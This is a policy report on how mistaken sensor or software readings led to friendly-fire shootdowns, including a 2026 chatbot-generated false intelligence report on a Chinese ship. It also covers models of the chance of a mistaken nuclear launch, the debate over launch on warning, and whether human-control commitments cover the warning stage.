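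The first reading also persisted after the shooting. More than nine hours later, the Vincennes was still reporting that it had hit a descending F-14 with a Mode II code. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statement with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both points.

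### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers thought it was heading for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no friendly reply. According to the British board of inquiry, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

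The board found that the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, because it covered weapons from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery lacked its usual communication links, so it had no wider picture of the air traffic. The soldiers had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) also describes failures on all sides, including soldiers who apparently lacked training and a necessary piece of equipment.

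The next day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned that a radar had locked onto him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to another Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, but those two aircraft made up nearly one in five of the roughly 11 targets that Patriots engaged. Friendly aircraft were so common, and enemy missiles so rare, that even a very small chance of confusing them produced a large share of wrong engagements. The panel also noted that the Patriot's mostly automatic operation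 suited a heavy missile attack, which these crews did not face.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defense unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation. The unit's operator mistook the Boeing 737 for a cruise missile heading toward the capital.

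Iran's accident investigators found that the unit had not realigned its radar properly after moving to a new position. The directions the radar showed were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from somewhere else. Looking at the same display again would have repeated the error. Other people had the information that would have corrected it, since military controllers had cleared the flight to leave and several airliners had taken off safely that morning.

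The operator needed permission to fire. He reported the target, but the message did not reach the coordination center. When no answer came, he fired, less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. He launched a second missile about 30 seconds later. An Iranian commander later said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

Iran denied shooting the airliner down for three days. Its investigators then blamed the misaligned radar and the operator's failure to follow procedure. A Canadian government team concluded in 2021 that the operator had probably acted on his own, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. The team put more of the blame on senior Iranian officials, who had kept the airspace open while their air defenses were on high alert. Both findings can be true, because closing the airspace would have prevented the deaths even with the radar misaligned.

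### The USS Gettysburg

The USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman on the night of 21 to 22 December 2024. The carrier's jets had attacked the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had fired drones and missiles in return. As the jets came back to land, the Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute. The cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis had fired that night, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

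According to the Navy investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, people on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had labeled both jets "unknown". They also assumed that IFF or Link 16, a network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, would identify a friendly jet. Both systems had been unreliable for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

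Other safeguards were also weak at the time. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead was also having trouble. It cites one account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The people on watch did not clearly understand which functions were working.

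Like a silent radar, a missing friendly signal is strong evidence only if the equipment rarely fails. Suppose a crew initially thinks a missile and a friendly jet are equally likely. If friendly jets fail to show the signal 1 time in 100, its absence makes a missile 99 percent likely. If they fail to show it half the time, a missile is only 67 percent likely. A crew that wrongly believes its equipment works will treat a missing signal as much stronger evidence than it is.

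The carrier's staff had better information. A military lawyer there noticed friendly symbols on what others had labeled a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The investigators concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. They found that the captain had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. They also blamed a lack of joint training, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The captain lost his post in January 2025, and the Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. One official said the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers.

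The Navy seems to have judged the Gettysburg's captain by a stricter standard than it applied to Rogers in 1988. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, while the Gettysburg investigators asked what the captain could have known from all the information available. Rogers would have had trouble meeting the later standard, because the correct altitude was on a console near him.

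In a more recent case, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es at the start of March 2026, and everyone on board survived. New Lines Magazine reported that both governments had acknowledged friendly fire but not explained it, while unofficial accounts disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery was responsible. Until that is settled, we can't draw useful conclusions about automated identification from the case.

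### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

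Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident on 18 September in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The whole account comes from that one investigation, which cites four unnamed people. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, did not respond to CNN. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying.

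The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and secret intercepts, and wrongly concluded that the cargo was for nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined the two kinds of material itself, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both. The difference matters because an analyst who chose the material would at least have known what the chatbot's answer was based on.

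The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a story by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, describes such a report as the kind of document that military officials trust.

That format hid the claim's provenance, the record of which sensor, model or document it came from. Suppose a manifest lists a machine part, an intercepted message mentions the buyer, and a chatbot guesses that the part is for a nuclear weapons program. On the analyst's screen, the guess is obviously a chatbot's. Once it appears as a plain statement in a standard report, a commander may assume that the intercept mentioned nuclear weapons, or that an analyst reached the conclusion by comparing the documents. The chatbot would still be the only source for the nuclear claim, however many offices forwarded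 the report, but the reference to both open and secret sources can look like confirmation.

A report's format is evidence of quality only if reports in that format rarely contain false claims. An analyst who has to write each report from the original documents has a chance to notice when the documents don't support the conclusion. AI can produce the same headings and confident prose without working through the documents. If it often does, readers should give reports in the standard format less weight, even though they look the same as before.

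The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts with checking the underlying information and catching the mistake. It is unclear whether a rule required that check or someone became suspicious. The analysts had an advantage over the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, because the cargo ship was slow and was not about to hit anyone.

The military had already committed people and aircraft because of the false claim. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding, and China might well have only protested. One source said that AI tools had made similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* adds that, according to several officials, the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

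Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The senators also want an inquiry into the 28 February 2026 strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, according to *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. Press reports link the strike to outdated map data in an AI targeting system.

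### Pakistan waits

On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flies at nearly three times the speed of sound. Pakistan's air force detected it over India and tracked it for about seven minutes, including a little under four in Pakistani airspace, until it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan had correctly detected a missile from a nuclear-armed rival, but its officers had to judge whether India had meant to fire it.

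Pakistan had good reasons to doubt that it was under attack. India had fired only one missile, and the two countries were not in a crisis. After the crash, it was also clear that the missile had carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan did not retaliate. Its military announced the incident the next day and demanded an explanation. The day after that, India admitted an accidental launch, which it blamed on a technical malfunction during maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

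Pakistan may have come closer to firing back than the public statements suggested. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something seemed wrong. Pakistan also complained that India had not warned it promptly, although the two militaries have a hotline.

Pakistan's leaders deserve credit for waiting, but waiting was easier for them than for Rogers, who believed he could lose his ship if he delayed. Once the missile had crashed and no others had followed, Pakistan lost almost nothing by taking another day to find out what had happened.

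### Where the errors began

| Case | How the first error began | Why it lasted, or what ended it | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An operator attached a stray code to the wrong aircraft | The captain's adviser did not check his console | Under 4 minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified an aircraft as a missile | The transponder and communication links were not working | About 1 minute |
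| Flight 752, 2020 | A unit did not realign its radar after moving | The operator fired without permission | Under 1 minute |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | A crew relied on failing identification equipment | No one corrected the label in time | Two launches in about 1 minute |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Officials checked the source | Long enough to check |

In two of these cases, the Tornado and the Chinese ship, the first error was clearly the software's. In the others, equipment gave a misleading or incomplete picture, and people made it worse by setting a device wrongly or assuming it worked. Procedures contributed in almost every case. The Vincennes crew had to assume an unknown aircraft was hostile, the Patriot crew had learned to trust the computer, and the Gettysburg went into combat after little training with the jets it was protecting.

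A more accurate detector would probably have saved the Tornado. It would have helped less in the other cases, because someone already had the correct information. On the Vincennes it was on a nearby console, and off Yemen it was on the carrier. In Tehran, military controllers knew that an airliner was taking off. The crews needed a quick way to get that information and a reason to look for it before firing.

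In all four shootdowns in the table, operators also misread silence. Rogers's crew took an unanswered radio call as a sign of hostility, as the Patriot crew did with an unanswered IFF query. The operator in Tehran heard nothing from his commanders and fired. The Gettysburg's crew saw no friendly signal and assumed there was no friendly aircraft. A fault or a poor choice of channel could explain the silence in every case, but crews under attack had little time to consider that.

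Waiting helped only when someone used the time to look at different evidence. Rogers gained nearly two minutes by holding his fire at 20 miles, but nobody used them to compare the reported descent with the altitude on the consoles. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship went back to the intelligence behind the report, the only evidence that could show the chatbot was wrong.

These cases are only a partial guide to nuclear warning, because a cruiser captain or missile battery operator can launch within seconds of a first reading and a satellite operator in Colorado can't. The calls and conferences that follow a missile warning give other people a chance to object, but those people may all be relying on the same operator's report, as Rogers was.

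### The cases nobody investigates

These cases make quick reactions look worse than they are, because inquiries usually follow disasters. In April 1988, less than three months before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the USS Wainwright fired at an Iranian F-4 that had ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. The missile damaged the aircraft, which was a real fighter, and the U.S. Department of Defense report on the Vincennes covers the engagement in one sentence.

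Slow reactions can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf then got revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty counted the memory of the Stark among the pressures on Rogers. The new rules reduced the risk of another attack like the one on the Stark but made a mistaken shootdown more likely.

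Seck reports that the Houthis had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times by the end of 2024. Comparing that number with the one known incident of a ship firing on its own jets does not give an error rate, because it leaves out every time a crew correctly recognized a friendly jet or an airliner, and any harmless mistakes the Navy did not disclose.

A few such mistakes become public by chance. On 8 June 1988, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilots answered and turned as the ship instructed, which brought them dangerously close to another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers filed a formal protest, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

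## How can one mistaken warning lead to escalation?

The USS Halyburton's mistake ended with a letter of apology, but between nuclear powers, a mistaken warning could start a war. A leader might launch missiles in response. One side's precautions might alarm the other, or a conventional attack might begin a conflict that later turns nuclear.

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that he worried more about a regional war turning nuclear than about a surprise mass attack on the United States. He warned that leaders in such a crisis might have very little time, and that one side could misread a military move as preparation for a total attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*.

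### Firing on a false alarm

In the first pathway, described in *False Alarms, True Dangers* (Barrett, 2016), several failures must happen in a row. A sensor or computer reports an attack that isn't happening, officers take the report seriously enough to bring in the country's leader, and the leader orders a launch before anyone finds the error. In 1979 and 1980, American officers stopped every known alarm before it reached the president.

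A crisis removes some of these barriers. An alarm that officers can't explain in time may go to the leader even if they don't believe it. The leader will also be more ready to believe it.

A false alarm could also be deliberate. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that terrorists or a smaller state might insert false missile data into a warning system to provoke a war between larger powers. Dual phenomenology would make this harder, unless the attacker broke in at a point after the system combines satellite and radar data.

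### When a lost sensor looks like an attack

An attacker would have good reason to blind the other side's satellites and radars just before launching. An unexplained outage during a crisis is therefore some evidence of an attack, and it removes a sensor that might have shown there was none.

According to Bruce Blair, NORAD's old crisis rules let officers report high confidence in an attack on the basis of worrying intelligence and an unexplained outage, even if no missile had been detected. There is no evidence that they ever did so. According to an older Russian study quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Soviet and Russian procedures were similar in that an attack on key parts of the warning or command system could count as the start of a first strike.

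Suppose half of all attacks would begin by disabling a certain radar, which otherwise fails without explanation on 1 day in 100. An outage is then 50 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one, a likelihood ratio of 50. In calm conditions, an outage raises the chance of an attack that day from 1 in 365,000 to about 1 in 7,300. In a crisis where the chance was already 1 percent, it rises to 34 percent. But if heavy use and attempted hacking make ordinary failures five times as common during the crisis, the ratio drops to 10 and the chance rises only to 9 percent, so officers who use the peacetime failure rate will overestimate the danger.

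An outage is harder to interpret when it follows a detection. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite that detects flares near the American missile fields and then stops transmitting because orbital debris has hit it. No other Russian satellite covers the area, and one of the northern radars has been failing its tests. The flares might be burning gas or sunlight on clouds, but the operators can't check again and still have to report to their superiors.

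Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, treats lost communications as one sign of an attack. Soviet engineers developed it in the 1980s so that the country could retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Barrett describes sensors that detect the light, radioactivity, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detect an explosion and the links to the leadership have failed, an officer in a bunker can launch. Accounts differ on how much of this the Soviet Union put into service, and the system is usually off in calm periods.

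A terrorist bomb or an exploding asteroid could be mistaken for the explosion. About eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and in October 1990 American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event. The Defense Department took months to identify it. An asteroid would have to explode near a Russian command post, during a crisis, at about the time communications failed, so a war is very unlikely to begin this way. Perimeter may even reduce the overall danger, because leaders who trust it have less reason to launch on warning.

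### When each side's alert confirms the other's

A country can reverse protective steps, but its adversary may see them before it does. Suppose a faulty computer in Colorado shows incoming missiles, and the United States sends bombers into the air. Russia detects the bombers but doesn't know about the false alarm, and its own sensors show nothing that would explain the move, so the bombers look like preparation for an attack. Russia disperses its mobile missiles and sends more submarines to sea. American officers, still trying to explain the first alarm, now see Russian forces preparing for war and conclude that the alarm may have been right.

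The Russian moves are poor confirmation, because the American bombers caused them. Suppose both sides begin with a 1 percent estimate of an attack, and such preparations are normally ten times as likely when a country is about to attack as when it is not. An American analyst who applies that ratio will raise the estimate to 9 percent, and a second round of the same reasoning will raise it to 50 percent, although neither government has planned an attack. If Russia would have dispersed its missiles in response to the bombers whether or not it planned to attack, the correct ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should hardly change.

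The other side's alert should raise the analyst's estimate of an attack a little, even if it may be a reaction to an alert by the analyst's own side. A frightened government is more likely to strike first, which is the "multiplier" effect that Thomas Schelling described. The analyst has to separate preparations made in reaction from those that reveal a plan to attack, and the two can look identical in satellite images.

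There is little historical evidence for such a spiral. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces were on raised alert for almost exactly the same 30 days as American forces, but both were responding to the crisis as well as to each other. The United States raised its alert level during the Middle East war of October 1973 and on 11 September 2001, and neither alert led to nuclear escalation. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines in response to false alarms, with no known Soviet reaction.

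During Able Archer in November 1983, escalation stopped after one step, when General Perroots recommended against raising the American alert to match the Soviet one. He did not know how worried the Soviet side was. If he had known, he might have felt obliged to raise the American alert.

Governments can choose protective steps that are less likely to alarm an opponent. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president who doubts a warning could ready submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground. But bombers are the forces that most need to move to survive. Submarines already at sea don't need to make a visible move to survive, which is another reason a country that has them can stay calmer.

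### A conventional strike on a mistaken report

Conventional forces can fire without a leader's permission, as the Vincennes and the Gettysburg did. If they mistakenly fire on a target that belongs to a nuclear power, they may start a fight that later threatens nuclear forces.

Barrett illustrates the later stages with an invented crisis. A Norwegian warship hits a Russian one in Arctic fog. Russia sends more ships, and some of them fire on Norwegian vessels that have ignored warning shots. NATO ships fire back. Fighting then spreads to Ukraine after its government collapses, and NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts there to weaken Russia's ground troops. Russian leaders think NATO is trying to stop them from using their regional nuclear weapons, and they consider such an attempt grounds for a nuclear response. A false detection could easily replace fog as the cause of the first incident,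 for example if a ship's computer classified a patrol aircraft as an incoming missile.

Bombing the command posts is the most dangerous step. American air doctrine calls for destroying an enemy's air defenses and command centers early, and some of these may also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. Barrett distinguishes two ways this can go wrong, and a mislabeled target could cause either. In inadvertent escalation, leaders order an attack without realizing that the enemy will see it as a threat to its nuclear weapons. In accidental escalation, leaders know where the limit is, but their forces cross it by mistake, perhaps by bombing the wrong building.

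A conventional missile could also be mistaken for a nuclear one. The United States has considered putting conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles, which would look the same as nuclear missiles on Russian radar. Even one might lead Russian leaders to fear that it would explode high in the atmosphere and disable their electronics, the same fear that the Norwegian rocket raised in 1995.

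This pathway takes days, so people have more chances to stop it than after a false missile warning. Pakistan's restraint over the Indian missile in 2022 stopped it at the first step. But a government may find it harder to accept that an incident was an accident if its own people have died or fighting has already begun.

### The model of Barrett, Baum and Hostetler

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) found only a handful of attempts in seven decades to calculate how likely any of this is. The most detailed estimate for false alarms comes from Barrett and colleagues, who modeled the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked.

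They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In simplified form, it gives this:

launches per year = serious false alarms per year × P(alarm reaches the leader) × P(leader launches)

Barrett and colleagues made the calculation separately for calm periods and crises, then added the results. They also included nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other. Because they did not know the input values, they ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing every input at random from a plausible range.

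| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment conferences per year | 0 or 2 | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 |
| Display conferences on possible threats per year | 43 to 255 | The same counts |
| Chance of a crisis each year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches, in calm | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One case, the 1995 rocket |
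| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

In a crisis, the model also counts less serious alarms that officers can't resolve in time. If they need y minutes on average and have w minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

The most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. An American president would most likely have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack by Russian land-based missiles, and only 0.3 percent of alarms would remain unexplained when that time ran out. A Russian leader facing an apparent attack by American land-based missiles would most likely have 16 minutes, and about 1 percent of alarms would remain unexplained. If the missiles seemed to come from a nearby submarine, the American president would have about three minutes, and 40 percent of alarms would remain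 unexplained. Barrett and colleagues thought Russian leaders would most likely have no time to decide in that situation, so practically every alarm would remain unexplained.

The average result was a 2 percent chance per year of a mistaken launch by either country. The median was 0.9 percent, or about once in 110 years, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. Calm periods and crises each contributed about half of the risk, because crises are more dangerous per day but are rare and short.

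When Barrett and colleagues assumed that no leader would believe an alarm in a calm period, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 percent.

Four inputs widened the range the most: the time leaders have, the number of threat assessment conferences, whether the apparent missiles come from land or from submarines, and the chance that a leader launches. Uncertainty about nuclear terrorism made little difference, because the model produced far fewer false warnings from terrorism than from ordinary faults.

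### How far to trust the numbers

The chance that a leader launches is one of the most important inputs, but there is almost no evidence for it. Barrett and colleagues used a standard formula for events that have never happened. If there have been n opportunities and no launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). This gives one half with no cases and one third with the 1995 rocket as the only case. If Pavel Podvig is right to doubt that Boris Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal during that alarm, the case doesn't count, and the estimated chance of a launch in calm periods rises from a third to a half. The estimate mostly reflects the lack of evidence, so it rises when a case is removed even though nothing suggests that leaders are more likely to launch.

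Barrett and colleagues also found that halving the number of false alarms would not halve the risk, because the same formula counts every alarm that officers dismissed as evidence that they dismiss alarms reliably. Fewer alarms provide less of this evidence, so the estimated chance that the next one reaches the leader is higher.

The false alarm counts are real data, but they cover seven years in one country and are more than four decades old. Barrett and colleagues applied them to Russia as well. Several of the threat assessment conferences they counted began without confirmation from a second sensor, so the model may overstate how convincing those alarms were.

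The absence of war is a weak check on estimates of the risk of a mistaken launch. Barrett and colleagues considered the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If the chance of a mistaken launch had been 7 percent a year, the chance of getting through that period without one would have been only about 7 percent. At 0.9 percent a year it would have been 72 percent, and at 0.02 percent a year, 99 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the highest of these estimates, but it does little to distinguish the middle one from the lowest.

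Barrett and colleagues left alert interaction out of their model. They assumed that false alarms and crises occur independently, and that the two governments' actions don't affect the likelihood of a crisis. In the model, therefore, a false alarm can't create a crisis, and a crisis can't produce more false alarms. These assumptions would make the estimate too low. However, they thought their figures for the chance of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism were probably too high. They advised readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any single number.

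Nobody seems to have updated the estimate. Barrett's 2016 paper added the conventional and Perimeter pathways but gave no new probabilities. In 2018, Baum and colleagues expanded the model to 14 scenarios and collected 60 historical incidents. They declined to calculate a probability because experts disagree so much about how close each incident came to war that it would require "considerable guesswork".

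The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study that Congress requested, also casts doubt on overall estimates. Its committee found little direct evidence to base them on and thought their relevance to policy was unclear. It saw more value in using such models to compare options or answer narrower questions.

In the 2013 model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and to 0.5 percent if only one does. It also falls to 0.5 percent if both take their forces off alert half the time without the other knowing when. The off-alert result follows almost directly from the assumption that no one launches while off alert. The submarine result is more informative because it shows how much of the modeled danger comes from alarms that leave leaders only a few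 minutes to respond.

### The case for acting early

American officials call the option to launch missiles before incoming warheads land "launch under attack". Barrett and colleagues use that term only for a launch that waits for warnings from both satellites and radar, but most of the arguments apply to any launch on warning. Falcone and colleagues trace the American posture to 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet warheads could destroy the land-based missiles and their command posts.

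An attack can prevent retaliation by destroying the missiles or by killing everyone who could order their launch. A missile from an enemy submarine near the coast could hit Washington within minutes. A president who waits for certainty might die before ordering a response, or might survive without any way to reach American submarines.

The other argument for launching on warning is that it can discourage an enemy from striking first. A government that thinks its opponent will hesitate may hope to destroy most of the opponent's weapons on the ground, but it has much less to gain if it expects to hit empty silos. This argument works even if the threatened country would never really launch on warning, as long as the enemy can't be sure of that.

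Some Russian analysts find this persuasive, according to Barrett. They worry that too few Russian weapons would survive an American first strike. This fear grew in 2006, when two American scholars, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued that the United States could carry one out. A country with this fear may keep its policy of launch on warning even if its warning satellites are unreliable, and its leaders could then make more mistakes.

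### The case for waiting

A country that launches missiles on a false warning cannot recall them, so what it intended as retaliation starts a war. A country with submarines at sea can wait and still respond. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) concludes that keeping missiles ready for rapid launch significantly raises the risk of a mistaken attack and brings no appreciable security benefit.

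Land-based missiles may be less vulnerable than planners once feared. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survived a first strike. They add that the United States would need fewer warheads afterwards, because many Russian silos would already be empty. These simulations weaken the case for a quick launch, though they provide less evidence about whether the president and the communication links would survive.

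Defenders of the present posture also point to the submarines. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* summarizes their view that the option to launch on warning does no harm, because American forces can withstand a first attack and nothing requires a president to use the option. Critics accept the point about submarines but disagree about how a president would behave. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option creates pressure to use it before it expires, and General Butler's description of a system biased toward launch supports their argument.

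Falcone and colleagues favor "decide under attack", a compromise proposed by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike, and would cancel it if the warning proved false. If the president died or lost contact, the forces would carry out the strike.

A delayed launch order deals well with the fear of losing control, but a communication failure, which would prevent a launch under an ordinary order, could instead prevent the cancellation. The missiles would then be launched because of a false alarm and a broken link. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack and then cut communications, though they expect other channels to survive if there has been no real attack. A safer version would also require evidence of nuclear explosions before the delayed order took effect, which is roughly how the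 Soviet "preliminary command" described by Gennady Khromov worked.

The case for waiting is strongest for the United States, which always has submarines at sea. Waiting is riskier for a country that has fewer submarines or poor communications with them. But Soviet planners apparently thought they could lose most of their mobile launchers and still retaliate, so a country can wait without having forces like those of the United States.

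### What the three governments have published

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) is the clearest recent statement of American policy. The United States can launch while an attack is under way, but it "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. The president's guidance also told the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch during an attack. Land-based missiles stay on daily alert and some submarines are always at sea, while bombers are kept at various lower levels of readiness.

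The document does not specify how confident a president must be before launching. The only publicly known threshold is for an earlier step, in which officers telephone the White House if their confidence in the threat is medium or high. The president decides whether to launch, and could legally order it on weaker evidence than most officers would want.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon plans to put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. This could make warnings harder to interpret, because a single missile in a regional war might be conventional, a limited nuclear strike or the start of a larger attack. The Pentagon may also put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, which could make Russia and China less afraid of a disarming first strike and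 so less inclined to launch early.

The public does not know what the revised guidance will say about launching under attack. Two senators have asked for a classified briefing on the administration's nuclear policy review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

Russia's 2024 doctrine, as Podvig quotes it, does not specify what makes data about a launch "reliable" enough for a nuclear response. An older Russian study suggests that satellite data might matter less in a crisis, when the command system has already moved to its combat mode. If that is still true, Russia may require less evidence when a misunderstanding is more likely. But Podvig also presents evidence that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions before responding, and no recent public document shows which practice Russia now follows.

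China has published even less. American officials think it is preparing for early counterstrikes, but no public Chinese document gives the level of confidence China would require before launching one. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) repeats a description of China's nuclear-use doctrine as "opaque". China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A launch on a false warning would break that promise, even if the leaders who ordered it believed they were retaliating.

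## Do present rules on human control cover the warning stage?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of their nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are about the decision to use a weapon. A few could also cover the warning that leads to that decision, but none sets out what a person must check before passing on an automated detection.

### What governments have promised

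The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements of all seven states. The table gives the key wording of the main commitments, a US law and two international texts.

| Commitment | Key words |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
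| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Training "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US law (Section 1638), December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems |
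| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |

The word "informing" is important for warning. The United States put it into its own nuclear policy in October 2022, and the Trump administration kept it in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) also lists "detection, warning and attack characterization" first among the five essential functions of nuclear command and control, so a literal reading of American policy requires a human in the loop for warning too.

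The policy doesn't explain what the person in the loop has to do. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop" dates from 2012 and was meant for weapons. It requires an operator to select specific targets and authorize the attack, but a warning officer doesn't select targets. An officer who passes on a score from a screen might satisfy the policy just as well as one who first looks at the satellite image. People in the loop caught the errors during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but people were also in the loop when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

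Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for human control of weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions", but that aim does not cover a launch that a leader authorizes because of a false warning. Britain promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI in warning.

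The American law leaves the same gap. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks but declared that it should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section names the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision. Those safeguards can verify a launch order but not the reported attack that prompted it. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, also interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping final authorization with humans.

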